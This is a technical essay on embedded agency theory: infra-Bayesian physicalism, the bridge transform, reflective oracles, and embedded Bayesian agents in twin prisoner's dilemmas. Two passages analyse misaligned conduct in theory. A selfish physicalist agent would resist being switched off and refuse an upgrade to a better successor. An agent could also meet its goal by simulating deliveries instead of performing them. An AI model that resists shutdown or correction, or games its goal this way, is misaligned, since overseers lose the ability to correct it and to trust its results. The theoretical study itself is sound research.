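An agent that reasons about improving itself soon loses realizability because, as Kosoy noted on AXRP (2021), it cannot have a perfect model of itself. *Infra-Bayesianism*, an earlier theory by the same two researchers, deals with this by using a set of probability distributions instead of the single one a Bayesian uses. Such a set expresses what economists call *Knightian* uncertainty. The agent evaluates each policy by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set, and follows the policy whose worst result is best. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent does at least that well in expectation.

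Suppose P watches a stream of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a simple rule, and P doesn't know what determines the odd-numbered ones. A Bayesian P might model the odd bits as fair coin tosses. If only a third of them are 1s, none of its hypotheses fits the whole stream, and it may then fail to learn the rule for the even bits. An infra-Bayesian P can adopt a hypothesis that fixes the even bits and allows any distribution for the odd ones.

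In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a hypothesis describes the outputs of programs as well as the physical world. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of *computational universes*. Each member $y$ assigns an output, correct or not, to every program on some list, so the program that multiplies 7 by 9 returns 63 in one universe and 42 in another. (Programs that never halt get an output too, which is harmless because no evidence could contradict it.) Let $\Phi$ be the set of possible physical histories. A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a set of distributions over pairs $(y,x)$, with $y$ from $\Gamma$ and $x$ from $\Phi$.

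Each hypothesis can use its own $\Phi$, so one may describe the warehouse as parcels and another as atoms. The important part is how $\Theta$ relates $y$ to $x$. For example, if P runs a program on its computer, the program's output in $y$ should match the number on the screen in $x$.

### The bridge transform

The *bridge transform* converts a hypothesis of this kind into a belief about which programs the universe runs. Intuitively, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

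Take a route planner that reads today's orders and returns 0 for north or 1 for south. A machine behind the shelving may be running it. P's hypothesis gives these probabilities for what the machine does:

| Machine goes | If the planner returns 0 | If the planner returns 1 | Shared by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| South | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is half the sum of their differences, here $\tfrac12(0.5+0.5)=0.5$.

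Suppose the planner returns 0. We can split the machine's behaviour into cases where the planner runs and cases where it does not. In the second group, changing the planner's output to 1 would make no physical difference, so these cases have to fit under both distributions at once. They can account for at most 0.4 of going north and 0.1 of going south, or 0.5 in all. The planner must be running in the other half of the probability, all of which lies on north. In general, if $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ are the two distributions,

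$$\text{highest probability that the program goes unrun}=\sum_x \min(\phi_0(x),\phi_1(x)) = 1-d_{TV}(\phi_0,\phi_1).$$

This bound would be 1 if the machine behaved the same way whatever the planner returned, and 0 if the planner's output determined the machine's direction.

The result is only a lower bound. The probability that the planner runs could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. A closer look at the machine might reveal a circuit that always computes the route and a motor that sometimes doesn't follow it, in which case the probability would be 1.

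For the exact definition, Kosoy and Appel attach to each pair $(y,x)$ a set $\alpha$ of computational universes, namely those that the physical facts leave open. If every member of $\alpha$ gives a program the same output, the universe runs that program. A distribution over triples $(y,\alpha,x)$ belongs to the transformed hypothesis if it meets two conditions:

1. The true $y$ is always a member of $\alpha$.
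2. Take any function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to $\Gamma$. Replace every $y$ with $s(y)$, delete the cases in which $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$, and then forget $\alpha$. What remains must belong to the original hypothesis $\Theta$.

The second condition lets us change programs' outputs freely as long as we respect what the physical facts reveal. (Deleting cases leaves a total probability below 1, so the sets also contain these incomplete distributions.) The definition may not be final. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024), which applies the theory to physics, says that allowing every possible function $s$ does not yet feel fully principled.

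### Why one distribution is not enough

The bridge transform fails without Knightian uncertainty about the outputs of programs. Suppose P thought that the planner returns 0 or 1 with probability exactly 1/2 each, and that the machine ignores the planner completely. The transform should then allow for the possibility that the planner isn't run. But if we take some cases in which the planner isn't run and its output is 0, and change that output to 1, the total probability of 1 rises above 1/2. This contradicts P's hypothesis, so the second condition fails. Only complete distributions in which the planner always runs pass. If P is instead totally uncertain about the output, its hypothesis allows every split between 0 and 1, so the problem doesn't arise.

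Similarly, when an agent is certain of a computation's output, the transform counts the universe as running that computation. For example, if P assigns certainty to 2 + 2 = 4, the universe counts as running that sum regardless of what happens in the warehouse.

Knightian uncertainty about its own program also lets an agent compare its options. To consider taking the ten-dollar bill in the five-and-ten problem, the agent keeps only the distributions in which its program is certain to return 10. An agent that was sure of taking the five would have no distributions left, but one with total uncertainty about its own output always has some, even if its program in fact returns 5.

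Kosoy and Appel apply the transform to each hypothesis separately and then mix the results, because mixing the hypotheses first can erase evidence that a program is running. Suppose one hypothesis has the machine go wherever the planner directs, and another has it always go the opposite way. Under either hypothesis, the machine must be running the planner. But if P were an equal mixture of the two, the machine would go north with probability 1/2 whatever the planner returned, so P would contain no evidence that the planner was running.

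### Does a rock run the robot's program?

Any theory of this kind faces the old objection that almost every physical system implements every finite computation. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* attributes this argument to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. Arguments like theirs exploit the simple mapping account, which *Computation in Context* (2024) describes. On this account, an object implements a program if we can group its microscopic states into types and match those types to the program's states so that changes in the object mirror the program's steps.

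A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of states. We can match the first to "P reads the order list", the second to "P compares the aisles" and the third to "P goes north". If this matching were enough to make the rock run P, every rock in the yard would be a copy of P, and a robot that searched for its own program would find it everywhere. The entry *Computation in Physical Systems* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of what a genuine computer has that the rock lacks.

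Under the bridge transform, the rock's behavior does not depend on the answer. If P's program had returned "south", the rock would have warmed in exactly the same way, and only our labels for its states would have changed. The distribution over the rock's states is the same for both answers, so nothing about the rock requires the universe to be running P.

This seems to meet the objection in its usual form, but it leaves two gaps. The transform gives only a lower bound, so P can never be sure that the rock is not running P. The conclusion also depends on the agent's hypothesis. An agent that believed the rock's temperature depended on P's output would conclude that the rock runs P. A prior that favours simple hypotheses makes such a belief unlikely, but doesn't exclude it.

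Kosoy and Appel ask whether there is any objective fact about which programs the universe runs. They suggest there may be, because an agent that has learned a hypothesis is a physical object that now records it. A second agent who knows that the first is rational would have to agree that the fact is present in the world. Kosoy and Appel would like to see this possibility developed into a theorem.

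### How the agent finds itself

The agent's source code is $G$, and $G(h)$ is the action it returns after the history $h$. A program can always obtain its own code, by the same trick that lets a Gödel machine contain a description of itself. AIXI has no finite source code, so it could not search the universe for its own program.

To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers running its program $G$ on the input "red room", which might return "raise the left hand" or "raise the right hand". If the physical world would look different in the two cases, the universe runs $G$ on that input, which means that the agent exists there and sees a red room. The agent needs no bridge rule, because its percepts are the inputs on which the universe runs its code.

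The same method handles hypotheses about the agent's origins. AIXI takes its own existence for granted, so it can't favour a theory for explaining how AIXI came to exist. A physicalist agent can, because a hypothesis in which nothing ever runs $G$ has no bearing on what the agent should do. The agent can safely ignore that hypothesis and give more influence to those that predict its existence.

A hypothesis can also have the universe run $G$ on both a red room and a green room, in which case there are two copies with different experiences. But the theory does not count copies that have the *same* history. Kosoy's argument on AXRP starts with two servers in different rooms that run the same program, which most people would call two copies. If the servers are moved side by side and then replaced with one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, there is no clear point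 at which two copies become one. A computer with thicker wires raises the same puzzle. The theory therefore specifies only whether the universe runs $G(h)$, not how many times.

The number of different histories on which the universe runs the agent can be hard to establish. In the same interview, Kosoy described preliminary work on quantum mechanics in which an agent that does nothing exotic to itself exists in only one version. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later gave counterexamples in which the universe runs the agent on several incompatible histories. A weaker result did hold, which is that if standard quantum theory makes a set of observations very unlikely, the highest probability that no copy of the agent makes them is close to 1.

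### Copies with false memories

To choose a policy $\pi$, the agent must consider what the world would be like if its code followed $\pi$. The most direct approach would require $G(h)=\pi(h)$ for every history $h$, as updateless decision theory recommends. Kosoy and Appel reject this approach because it makes the agent responsible for copies that someone has started with invented memories. Such an agent could never rely on its memory, so nobody could guarantee that it learns anything.

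They therefore apply the requirement only to histories that count as real. For a given $y$ and $\alpha$, let $H_{y\alpha}$ be the set of histories $h$ that pass two tests:

- At every earlier point in $h$, the universe ran $G$ on the history up to then, and $G$ returned the action that $h$ records.
- Whenever $h$ records a result from the agent's computer, the result is correct.

The *fair counterfactual* for $\pi$ keeps the cases

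$$C^{\pi}_{\text{fair}}=\{(y,\alpha): G^y(h)=\pi(h)\ \text{for every } h\in H_{y\alpha}\},$$

where $G^y(h)$ is the action that $G$ returns in the computational universe $y$. The agent evaluates $\pi$ by the worst expected loss among these cases, where loss is the negative of utility, and picks the policy for which that figure is lowest.

Suppose someone builds candidate (d) on Tuesday with a memory of loading a truck on Monday, although nothing ran P's code on Monday's percepts. The full record fails the first test. P's policy does not cover what (d) does with that record, and P treats (d)'s behaviour as an external fact. The record would also fail if it showed P doing something P would never have done.

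Switching P off overnight does not break the chain, because the continuity is logical rather than physical, and the history resumes in the morning where it stopped. If (d)'s memories came from a twin that loaded the truck, the universe has run $G$ on every earlier part of the record, so those memories count as real even though (d)'s own body was never near the truck. Parfit's relation R might not hold in that case, depending on what one accepts as the right kind of cause.

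The definition is tentative. Kosoy and Appel had proved little to support it. Kosoy said on AXRP that they had not yet derived any bound on the agent's losses, but expected simple ones to follow, for example that an agent that can run a free experiment to identify the true universe will do as well as if it had known the answer from the start.

### The monotonicity principle

A physicalist agent's loss depends only on which programs the universe runs and what they return. The bridge transform also limits which losses the agent can reduce. Suppose P assigns a loss of 1 if the universe runs the route planner and 0 if it doesn't. P cannot rule out that the planner runs with probability 1, so the worst expected loss is 1 whatever P does to the machine. If P instead assigns a loss of 1 when the planner does not run, the worst expected loss is 0.5, and P can reduce it to 0 by making the machine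 follow the planner exactly.

A finer description of the world may always contain computations that a coarser one missed, so only a preference for more programs to run can influence what the agent does. Kosoy and Appel call this the *monotonicity principle*. The same fact matters in the 2024 work on quantum mechanics. There, the highest probability that the universe runs the agent on any given history is always 1, so only the probability of *not* running it is informative.

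For a selfish agent, one that cares only about its own experiences, Kosoy and Appel define the loss as

$$L_{\text{phys}}(y,\alpha)=\min_{h}\ \max_{d\,\text{continues}\,h} L(d).$$

Here $h$ ranges over the histories that the universe runs the agent through, each including the agent's latest action, and $d$ ranges over complete lifetimes. The best-off copy determines the loss. If a copy's life stops early, its loss is that of the worst possible continuation.

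Suppose losses run from 0 to 10, and two copies of a selfish P will live full lives with losses of 3 and 8. The overall loss is 3, the lower of the two. Adding a third copy with a loss of 9 would not change it, and no extra copy could raise it. If the first copy is destroyed early, the worst continuation of its life might have a loss of 10, and the overall loss would then be 8. If both are destroyed at the start, the overall loss is 10. No outcome is worse than death, so a selfish agent of this kind has a strong reason to resist being switched off.

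Agents with other goals face a similar restriction. P can prefer a day of punctual deliveries to a day of late ones, but it cannot consider an extra warehouse full of late parcels worse than no extra warehouse. Two such agents also cannot have exactly opposite goals, because the loss functions $L$ and $-L$ can both obey the principle only if $L$ is constant.

Most people believe that some lives and some worlds are worse than nothing, so the principle looks wrong as an account of human values. A year after publication, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection to the theory. The original work lists several possible responses: humans may not be perfect physicalists, the formalism may contain a mistake, no agent can ever be certain that its death is final, or we should accept the odd conclusions. None of these is very satisfying. The third, for example, has to assume that anyone who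 would rather die than suffer believes an afterlife is possible.

### A version without the principle

Kosoy later replaced the original, "liberal" bridge transform with a *conservative* one. It keeps the distributions in which as few programs run as the hypothesis permits, adds the variations needed to keep the outputs of unrun programs open, and discards the rest. In the route planner example, the liberal transform gave a range from 0.5 to 1, while the conservative transform gives only 0.5. P can now prefer that the planner not run and act on that preference, for instance by cutting the wire between the planner and the motor. The monotonicity principle no longer holds, and a selfish agent no longer has to judge its situation by its best-off copy.

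A drawback of this repair is that narrowing down a hypothesis can introduce new conclusions under the conservative transform, whereas under the liberal one it can only narrow down the conclusions. Suppose a world has a single physical state and a program that returns 1 or 2. If P places no constraint on the program's output, it follows under the conservative transform that the universe is not running the program. If P is then narrowed to an output of 1, it follows that the universe is running it, which the broader hypothesis had ruled out. The liberal transform would have left both possibilities open under the broader hypothesis.

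Kosoy, who now calls the theory *formal computational realism*, thinks the old principle is still right about something in learning, which is that an agent can find out that a program is running somewhere but can't become confident by observation that it is running nowhere. That seems right for P, which can confirm that a machine runs its code by watching it respond but can't search every circuit in the universe.

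### Which of the candidates contain the robot's program

Let $G$ be P's own code. Candidate (a), P on a second machine, runs $G$ by definition. If both machines have had the same history, there is only one fact about what $G$ returns, so P's choice determines what both machines do. If their histories differ, the same policy still determines what each one does.

Candidate (b), the rewritten program with the same behaviour, is less straightforward because $\Gamma$ lists programs by their code. In some computational universes, $G$ and (b) have different outputs, although in reality their outputs always match. Suppose (b) drives the second machine, whose route reveals what (b) returned.

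If P has proved that the two programs are equivalent, its hypothesis contains only universes in which their outputs agree. The route then reveals $G$'s output as well, so the bridge transform counts the second machine as running $G$. If P has no such proof and treats the outputs as unconnected, the machine's route would stay the same even if $G$'s output were different, and P has no reason to think that the machine runs $G$. A rewritten successor therefore counts as $G$ if P knows that the two are equivalent, but no program can prove this for every equivalent pair. Kosoy's later version defines hypotheses so that, roughly, a universe runs either both of two logically equivalent programs or neither.

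The theory applies this test to each history separately, so even (f), the version with the flipped sign, can count as running $G$ on some histories. In the shared aisle, where the goal makes no difference, P may be able to prove that (f) will do exactly what $G$ would do, and there (f) passes. Once (f) does something that $G$ would not have done, such as hiding a parcel to make it late, its record contains that action, so it fails the test for real histories and P's policy no longer extends to it. The strangers' program (e) could also pass for a while if it happened to make the same moves as $G$ for reasons P could verify, but P would find this hard to prove from (e)'s code.

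The better planner (c) raises the question of whether an upgrade is a kind of death. Kosoy said on AXRP that a fixed boundary between agent and world leaves out, among other things, the possibility that someone modifies the agent, "which you can view as a special case of getting destroyed". Under the formula for selfish agents, such a modification does count as destruction. Suppose a selfish P expects a loss of 4 if it keeps its code, while (c) would achieve a loss of 2 in the same body. Once (c) has overwritten P and begun to act differently, the universe no longer runs $G$ on the histories that follow. The formula therefore assigns those histories the worst continuation, with a loss of perhaps 10, and P refuses the upgrade. P would not mind if someone installed (c) on another machine and left P running.

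P's actual goal concerns parcels, so it has no such reason to refuse. It can decide whether to switch by treating (c) as another part of the world and estimating how many parcels would arrive on time afterward, without settling whether (c) is still P. Kosoy said in the same interview that a first study of self-improvement does not need physicalism, since an infra-Bayesian agent with a computer can already reason about what would happen if it built a smarter agent.

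A goal about parcels raises a different problem, because a physicalist agent's loss can depend only on programs. Its designers would have to define "parcels on time" using a program that simulates a warehouse, and the agent would then want the universe to run that program through histories with punctual deliveries. Kosoy accepts that such an agent does not distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it. P could apparently satisfy its goal by simulating one day of punctual deliveries on its own computer while the real parcels stayed on the shelves, much like an agent with a delusion box. Under the original theory, one such simulation would be enough, because the best history determines the loss.

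Kosoy's later work on how a physicalist agent could learn suggests another way to treat successors. The proposed agent has three parts: a simulator that carries out thought experiments, a learner that uses the results to write a program, and a controller that runs the program in the world. When the agent considers a policy for its learner, it takes into account how all three parts would behave together. If the learner writes a program (c) and the controller runs it, the agent's code has produced (c), and installing it does not end the agent. This approach requires the learner to stay fixed. To replace its learner, the agent must act on the outside world, and it then again has to choose a successor whose code is not $G$.

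## Embedded universal agents, which treat similar agents as evidence about themselves

A physicalist agent has to work out whether a machine runs the agent's program. Some agents don't need to know this, because they predict everything that will happen, including their own actions, and treat those actions as evidence about what similar machines will do. This works only if their hypotheses include worlds that contain agents like them, and for more than twenty years nobody knew how to ensure that.

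### The grain-of-truth problem

A Bayesian agent learns to predict another agent if its prior gives some probability to the policy the other agent follows. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a *grain of truth* in 1993. They proved that Bayesian players who meet it in a repeated game end up close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The condition is hard to meet because each player's best policy depends on its beliefs about the other player's policy.

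Suppose two identical robots choose between the north and south aisles every day, and both lose time if they meet. Each starts with two hypotheses it considers equally likely, that the other robot always goes north or that it always goes south. They break ties by going north, so they meet there on day 1. Each concludes that the other always goes north, so on day 2 both go south and meet again. Now neither robot has a hypothesis that fits, because neither had considered the policy they were both following, which was to go north on day 1 and then use the aisle the other robot did not use on day 1.

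Adding that policy to both hypothesis classes may not help, because it can change the policy that the robots follow. If the three hypotheses are equally likely, each robot now gives the other a 2/3 chance of going north on day 1, so both go south. They meet, and each concludes that the other always goes south. On day 2 both therefore take the north aisle and meet again, which rules out their last hypothesis.

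A solution needs a hypothesis class that contains the best policies of agents whose beliefs range over that class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) discusses one of the small classes with this property, which Kalai and Lehrer found for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every policy in it cooperates until some fixed round has passed or the other player has defected, and then defects forever. If P expects the other robot to stop cooperating after round 20, its best reply may be to stop after round 19, which is also a policy in the class.

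The class of all possible policies is too large to be useful, because no prior can give every policy a positive probability. For intermediate classes, theorists mostly proved impossibility results. AIXI doesn't solve the problem either, because its own policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses.

### Reflective oracles

Two robots that simulate each other never finish, but a *reflective oracle* lets both skip the simulation. The oracle answers whether a machine $T$, given input $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. $T$ can toss coins and consult the same oracle.

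The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above $p$ and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle must be allowed to answer randomly because some machines do the opposite of what it predicts. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the machine would never output 1 if the oracle always answered "yes" and would always output 1 if it always answered "no". But if the oracle answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the rules allow a random answer.

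Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that an oracle can follow these rules for every machine at once. The oracle's probabilities of answering "yes" to each question determine how all the machines behave, and their behaviour determines which answers the rules require. An oracle is reflective if its probabilities already give the required answers. If oracles could only say "yes" or "no", the contradicting machine would make this impossible. Because they can also randomise between the two with any probability, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that a reflective oracle exists. Similar reasoning proves that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium.

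A machine with access to the oracle can find another machine's output probability to any precision by asking whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. If the other machine sometimes runs forever, the oracle arbitrarily assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs so that the total is 1.

The grain-of-truth problem can be solved with a hypothesis class that contains every policy a machine with the oracle can compute. A suitable mixture of these policies is also in the class. So is a best response to the mixture, because the agent can use the oracle to compare the expected rewards of its actions, and a random answer does no harm when two actions are exactly tied. The class therefore contains the best policies of agents whose beliefs range over it.

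Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein published this approach in 2016. According to Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, the earlier work did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Their 2025 paper fully states and proves one. Its class of policies contains every computable policy and a best policy for every reasonable prior over the class. Players who know the repeated game they are in converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. If they don't know the game, they can still converge by *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true.

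These policies are all limit computable, although nobody can tell in general when a program's successive guesses at them are close enough.

### Agents that predict their own choices

Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced *Self-AIXI* in 2023. AIXI plans all its later choices in advance. Self-AIXI instead predicts them, using a second mixture over the policies it might be running, which it updates on its own past actions. It chooses the action that looks best if it then behaves as it predicts. A chess player does something similar by looking one move ahead and judging the position by how they usually play from there. As Self-AIXI repeatedly picks improvements, it learns to predict them, and looking one step ahead gradually achieves what longer planning would.

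Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under certain assumptions. One assumption, called a grain of truth, is that the policies Self-AIXI considers include its own. They did not construct a class of policies that meets this condition. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one using a reflective oracle, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports a similar solution.

Another assumption is that an unusual action won't leave the agent much further from optimal behaviour than its usual actions do. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this holds for all reasonable hypothesis classes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves the conjecture with a counterexample in which a badly chosen universal computer leads the agent to believe that any departure from its habits will end in disaster. The agent never departs from them, so it never learns otherwise. The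 same can happen to an agent that plans any fixed number of steps ahead.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that has no model of the world. For each available action, AIQI predicts the total reward it will receive over a fixed number of steps, and it usually takes the action with the highest prediction. These rewards depend on its later choices, which depend on its later predictions, so AIQI is also predicting itself and also needs a grain of truth. A reflective oracle can supply it. AIQI then becomes approximately optimal in the long run, helped by random actions at a small, constant rate, which keep it testing its beliefs.

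Kim and Lee also report that Self-AIXI is approximately optimal in the long run without the special assumptions. If this result and the counterexample are both correct, they must apply under different conditions.

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. So if it shares an aisle with its exact twin and sees itself cooperate, it learns about its own policy but not about the twin's.

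### Beliefs about whole universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google, removes this separation. Each hypothesis of its *embedded Bayesian agents* is a *universe* that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. When the agent acts, universes that predicted the action gain weight, as in joint AIXI. Joint AIXI had no grain of truth, so the paper uses a reflective oracle to construct a class that includes all computable universes and also universes in which several of these agents interact. An agent in such a universe learns to predict both itself and the others.

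To choose between the north and south aisles, the agent treats each action as evidence about which universe it is in. If all the universes it considers possible are deterministic, supposing that it goes north rules out every universe in which it goes south. For each action, the agent works out the reward it expects in the universes that remain, then compares the two. It acts as if its choice determined which universe it is in, although the actual universe may already have determined its choice.

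Like joint AIXI, the agent therefore follows evidential decision theory (EDT). As Kocurek argued of such agents, it does not need logical counterfactuals because it is uncertain which policy it runs. The mixture must give every finite history a positive probability so that the agent can always calculate what each action would imply. This condition is called a *grain of uncertainty*.

### Functional similarity

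Two agents can behave alike because they have a common origin, as AI systems built on the same base model do, or because they found similar solutions to the same problem. Meulemans and colleagues measure how strongly a prior links an agent's policy $\pi$ to its environment $\nu$, which includes any other agents. They define the degree of *functional similarity* as

$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

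The numerator is the prior weight of the universe in which $\pi$ meets $\nu$, and the denominator is the weight it would have if $\pi$ and $\nu$ were independent. The average of $S$ over all universes is the *mutual information* between policy and environment, the number of bits that knowing one provides about the other. If $S$ is zero for every universe, the agent behaves just like one that treats itself as separate from the world.

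Suppose P and the other robot might each be courteous or pushy in the aisle. P gives probability 0.45 to both being courteous, 0.45 to both being pushy, and 0.05 to each mixed case. If the two were independent, each case would have probability 0.25. The matching cases therefore have $S=\log_2(0.45/0.25)\approx0.85$ bits and the mixed cases about −2.32, for an average of 0.53 bits. If P learns that it is courteous, its probability that the other robot is courteous rises from 50% to 90%.

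This helps P predict a robot it has never met. The standard limit on a Bayesian predictor's total error is lower by exactly $S$ than with independent beliefs, so P can learn faster in a universe where the robots are alike and more slowly where they aren't. Averaged over P's own prior, its predictions are never worse than with independent beliefs.

A preference for simple universes creates such links automatically. Suppose P's program is 10,000 bits long. Describing a universe with two copies of P takes that program once, plus perhaps five bits for an instruction to run it again, so the universe has a weight of about $2^{-10{,}005}$. A universe with P and one particular unrelated program of the same length has a weight of only about $2^{-20{,}000}$. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior links policies and environments in this way whichever universal computer is used to define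 it, and that $S$ has no upper limit. The proof pairs policies with environments that share a complex subroutine, which a program could infer from the behaviour of either.

They suggest that a preference for simplicity would justify a high prior probability that another agent is a copy. That doesn't seem to follow. The two-copy universe is far more likely than one with any *particular* stranger, but there are so many possible strangers that their combined weight with P could be as high as $2^{-10{,}000}$. The prior odds that the other robot is a copy would then be only 1 to 32, or a probability of about 3%.

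Still, a small prior probability can grow quickly. Suppose a stranger would match each of P's choices with probability 1/2, and the other robot matches ten in a row. A stranger would do this only once in 1,024 tries, so the odds become 32 to 1 in favour of a copy.

### Embedded equilibria

What do these agents do when they have learned all they can about each other? Meulemans and colleagues call the result a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. Each agent's policy is the best one by its own beliefs, including what it infers from its own actions, and nothing that actually happens contradicts those beliefs. They prove that agents get as close to such an equilibrium as one likes, with probability as close to 1 as one likes, if:

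- each agent's prior gives positive weight to the actual universe, with all the agents in it;
- each agent's mixture contains a grain of uncertainty;
- each agent plays a best response by its beliefs, planning without a time limit;
- the agents repeat the same game forever, see all the moves and know their own rewards.

If all the agents also use the same mixture, their behaviour approaches an *embedded equilibrium*. They then agree on how a change in one agent's behaviour would relate to changes in the others'.

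In one example, two identical agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma without knowing that they are identical. The payoffs are 2 each for cooperating and 1 each for defecting, or 3 and 0 if only one defects. The agents care only about the current round. Each starts with probability $\alpha$ that the other is a copy, and otherwise regards its policy as an independent draw from the prior. They defect at first, but every round in which they make the same choice is evidence that they are copies. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a random policy defects in all of the first $k$ rounds against a defector. If the two are copies, only one policy has to pass this test, whereas two independent policies both have to pass it. The odds in favour of a copy after $k$ rounds of mutual defection are therefore

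$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

The agents switch to cooperation once these odds exceed 1, and then cooperate forever. For $\alpha=0.1$, they switch when $m_k$ falls below 1/9. But if policies that always defect against a defector have a combined weight above 1/9, the agents never switch. Permanent defection is then the equilibrium, and it fits both agents' beliefs as well as cooperation does in the other case.

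In more general environments, where agents cannot see everything and must also learn what brings reward, they reach a weaker equilibrium that allows for private information, called a subjective embedded equilibrium. This equilibrium guarantees little about how well the agents do. Any deterministic policies form one under some beliefs, because an agent can believe that changing course would be disastrous and so never find out whether it would be. Treating actions as evidence can make this worse, because an agent may think that changing course would itself show that it lives in a bad universe.

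Random exploration can correct such beliefs, but it also weakens the link between twins, as it did for the two robots with the chore. Two AIQI robots that care only about the current round could learn to defect in the aisle for the same reason.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the shared aisle, the robots get 3 parcels each for cooperating and 1 each for defecting, or 5 and 0 if only one defects. Suppose P thinks that the other robot will match its choice with probability $p$, whichever choice it makes. P's expected number of parcels is

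$$\text{cooperate: } 3p+0(1-p)=3p,\qquad \text{defect: } 1p+5(1-p)=5-4p.$$

Cooperating is better if $7p>5$, so $p$ must exceed 5/7, about 71%. At $p=0.9$, P expects 2.7 parcels from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. At $p=0.6$, it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting.

P does not have to be nearly certain that it faces a copy. Suppose the other robot is a copy with probability $c$ and otherwise a stranger that cooperates half the time. Then $p=c+(1-c)/2$, which exceeds 5/7 when $c$ is above 3/7, or about 43%.

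Defenders of causal decision theory (CDT) reply that P's choice is correlated with the other robot's but does not affect it, and that whatever the other robot does, P delivers more by defecting. On this view, cooperating to get evidence that the other robot cooperates is like taking an icy corner fast to get evidence that the floor is dry.

Meulemans and colleagues answer that CDT treats an action as an intervention from outside the system. This is appropriate for an agent that is outside, but an embedded agent's deliberation is part of its universe. If the agent ignores what its choice reveals about similar agents, its predictions get worse. It also does worse in this game, since two CDT twins get 1 each and two EDT twins get 3 each.

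The point about prediction seems right, but it doesn't settle the dispute. A defender of CDT can accept all of P's conditional probabilities, and agree that the twin will almost certainly match P, but deny that P should base its choice on them. The higher payoff is a better argument for EDT, at least for a designer who has to choose one decision theory for both robots. But this argument doesn't help the agent distinguish the twin from the icy floor, because both appear in its beliefs as correlations.

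In another of their examples, observations can do little to settle this dispute. An agent that treats itself as separate from its environment can also learn to cooperate with its twin if one of its hypotheses is that the environment copies its actions. It then believes that its cooperation *causes* the other robot's cooperation. This belief is false, but neither twin ever sees evidence against it because they always make the same choice.

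Another difficulty arises if P becomes certain that both robots will cooperate. The probability that P defects is then zero, as in the five-and-ten problem, so what P should expect from defecting is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define it as a limit. If P gives mutual cooperation probability $1-\varepsilon$ and mutual defection probability $\varepsilon$, then however small $\varepsilon$ becomes, P expects the other robot to defect if P does, so P cooperates. But if P instead gives probability $\varepsilon$ to defecting alone, it expects 5 parcels from defecting. In the limit, P is certain under both sets of beliefs that the two robots cooperate, but only the first set gives P a reason to cooperate. For an embedded equilibrium, nature or a designer has to specify how the agents' choices are related in cases that never occur.

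### The Reflective Universal Inductor

A reflective oracle fills in the missing outputs of programs that run forever, and it can do so arbitrarily. A mixture that relies on it therefore includes some predictions not based on any program's output. Meulemans and colleagues propose an alternative, the *Reflective Universal Inductor* (RUI), which leaves the missing probability out.

The RUI is a mixture $\rho$ over programs that can all consult an oracle about $\rho$ itself. The oracle answers whether, after the history $h$, $\rho$ assigns a probability greater than $p$ to the next bit being $b$. Its answers depend on $\rho$, which depends on what the programs do, which depends on the answers. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent solution exists, again with random answers allowed when the probability is exactly $p$. P can then use $\rho$ to predict a robot that is using $\rho$ to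 predict P, without either simulating the other.

The RUI has two disadvantages compared with a reflective oracle. All agents that use it must have the same prior, and for each bit of output, a program must set a limit on its questions before asking any. The second restriction rules out planning over an infinite future, but agents can still approach an equilibrium by planning further ahead and more accurately as time passes.

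Neither construction explains how agents could independently reach consistent beliefs about each other, because all the agents must consult the same oracle, whose answers are already consistent. No real computer can run these agents. A practical approximation would probably lose its grain of truth, and Meulemans and colleagues leave open how much of the theory would still hold.

### Correlation without identification

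An embedded Bayesian agent needs only the probability of what another machine will do given each action the agent itself could take, so it never has to identify a copy. In the shared aisle, P cooperates with any machine that it thinks is more than 5/7 likely to match its choice.

Candidate (a), P on a second machine, passes easily if both machines have had the same history. If their histories differ, the machines follow the same policy in different situations, so P's choice is evidence about (a)'s only if it reveals something about that policy. The same applies to (d), the robot with false memories. P's reaction to a blocked aisle may be good evidence about how (d) would react, but P's choice of parcel reveals little about (d), which is looking for yesterday's parcels.

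The rewritten program (b) counts the same as (a), because the prior sums over all programs that generate the same universe, however their code is written. P has to learn how (b) behaves, but unlike a physicalist P, it doesn't need a proof that (b) is equivalent to its own program.

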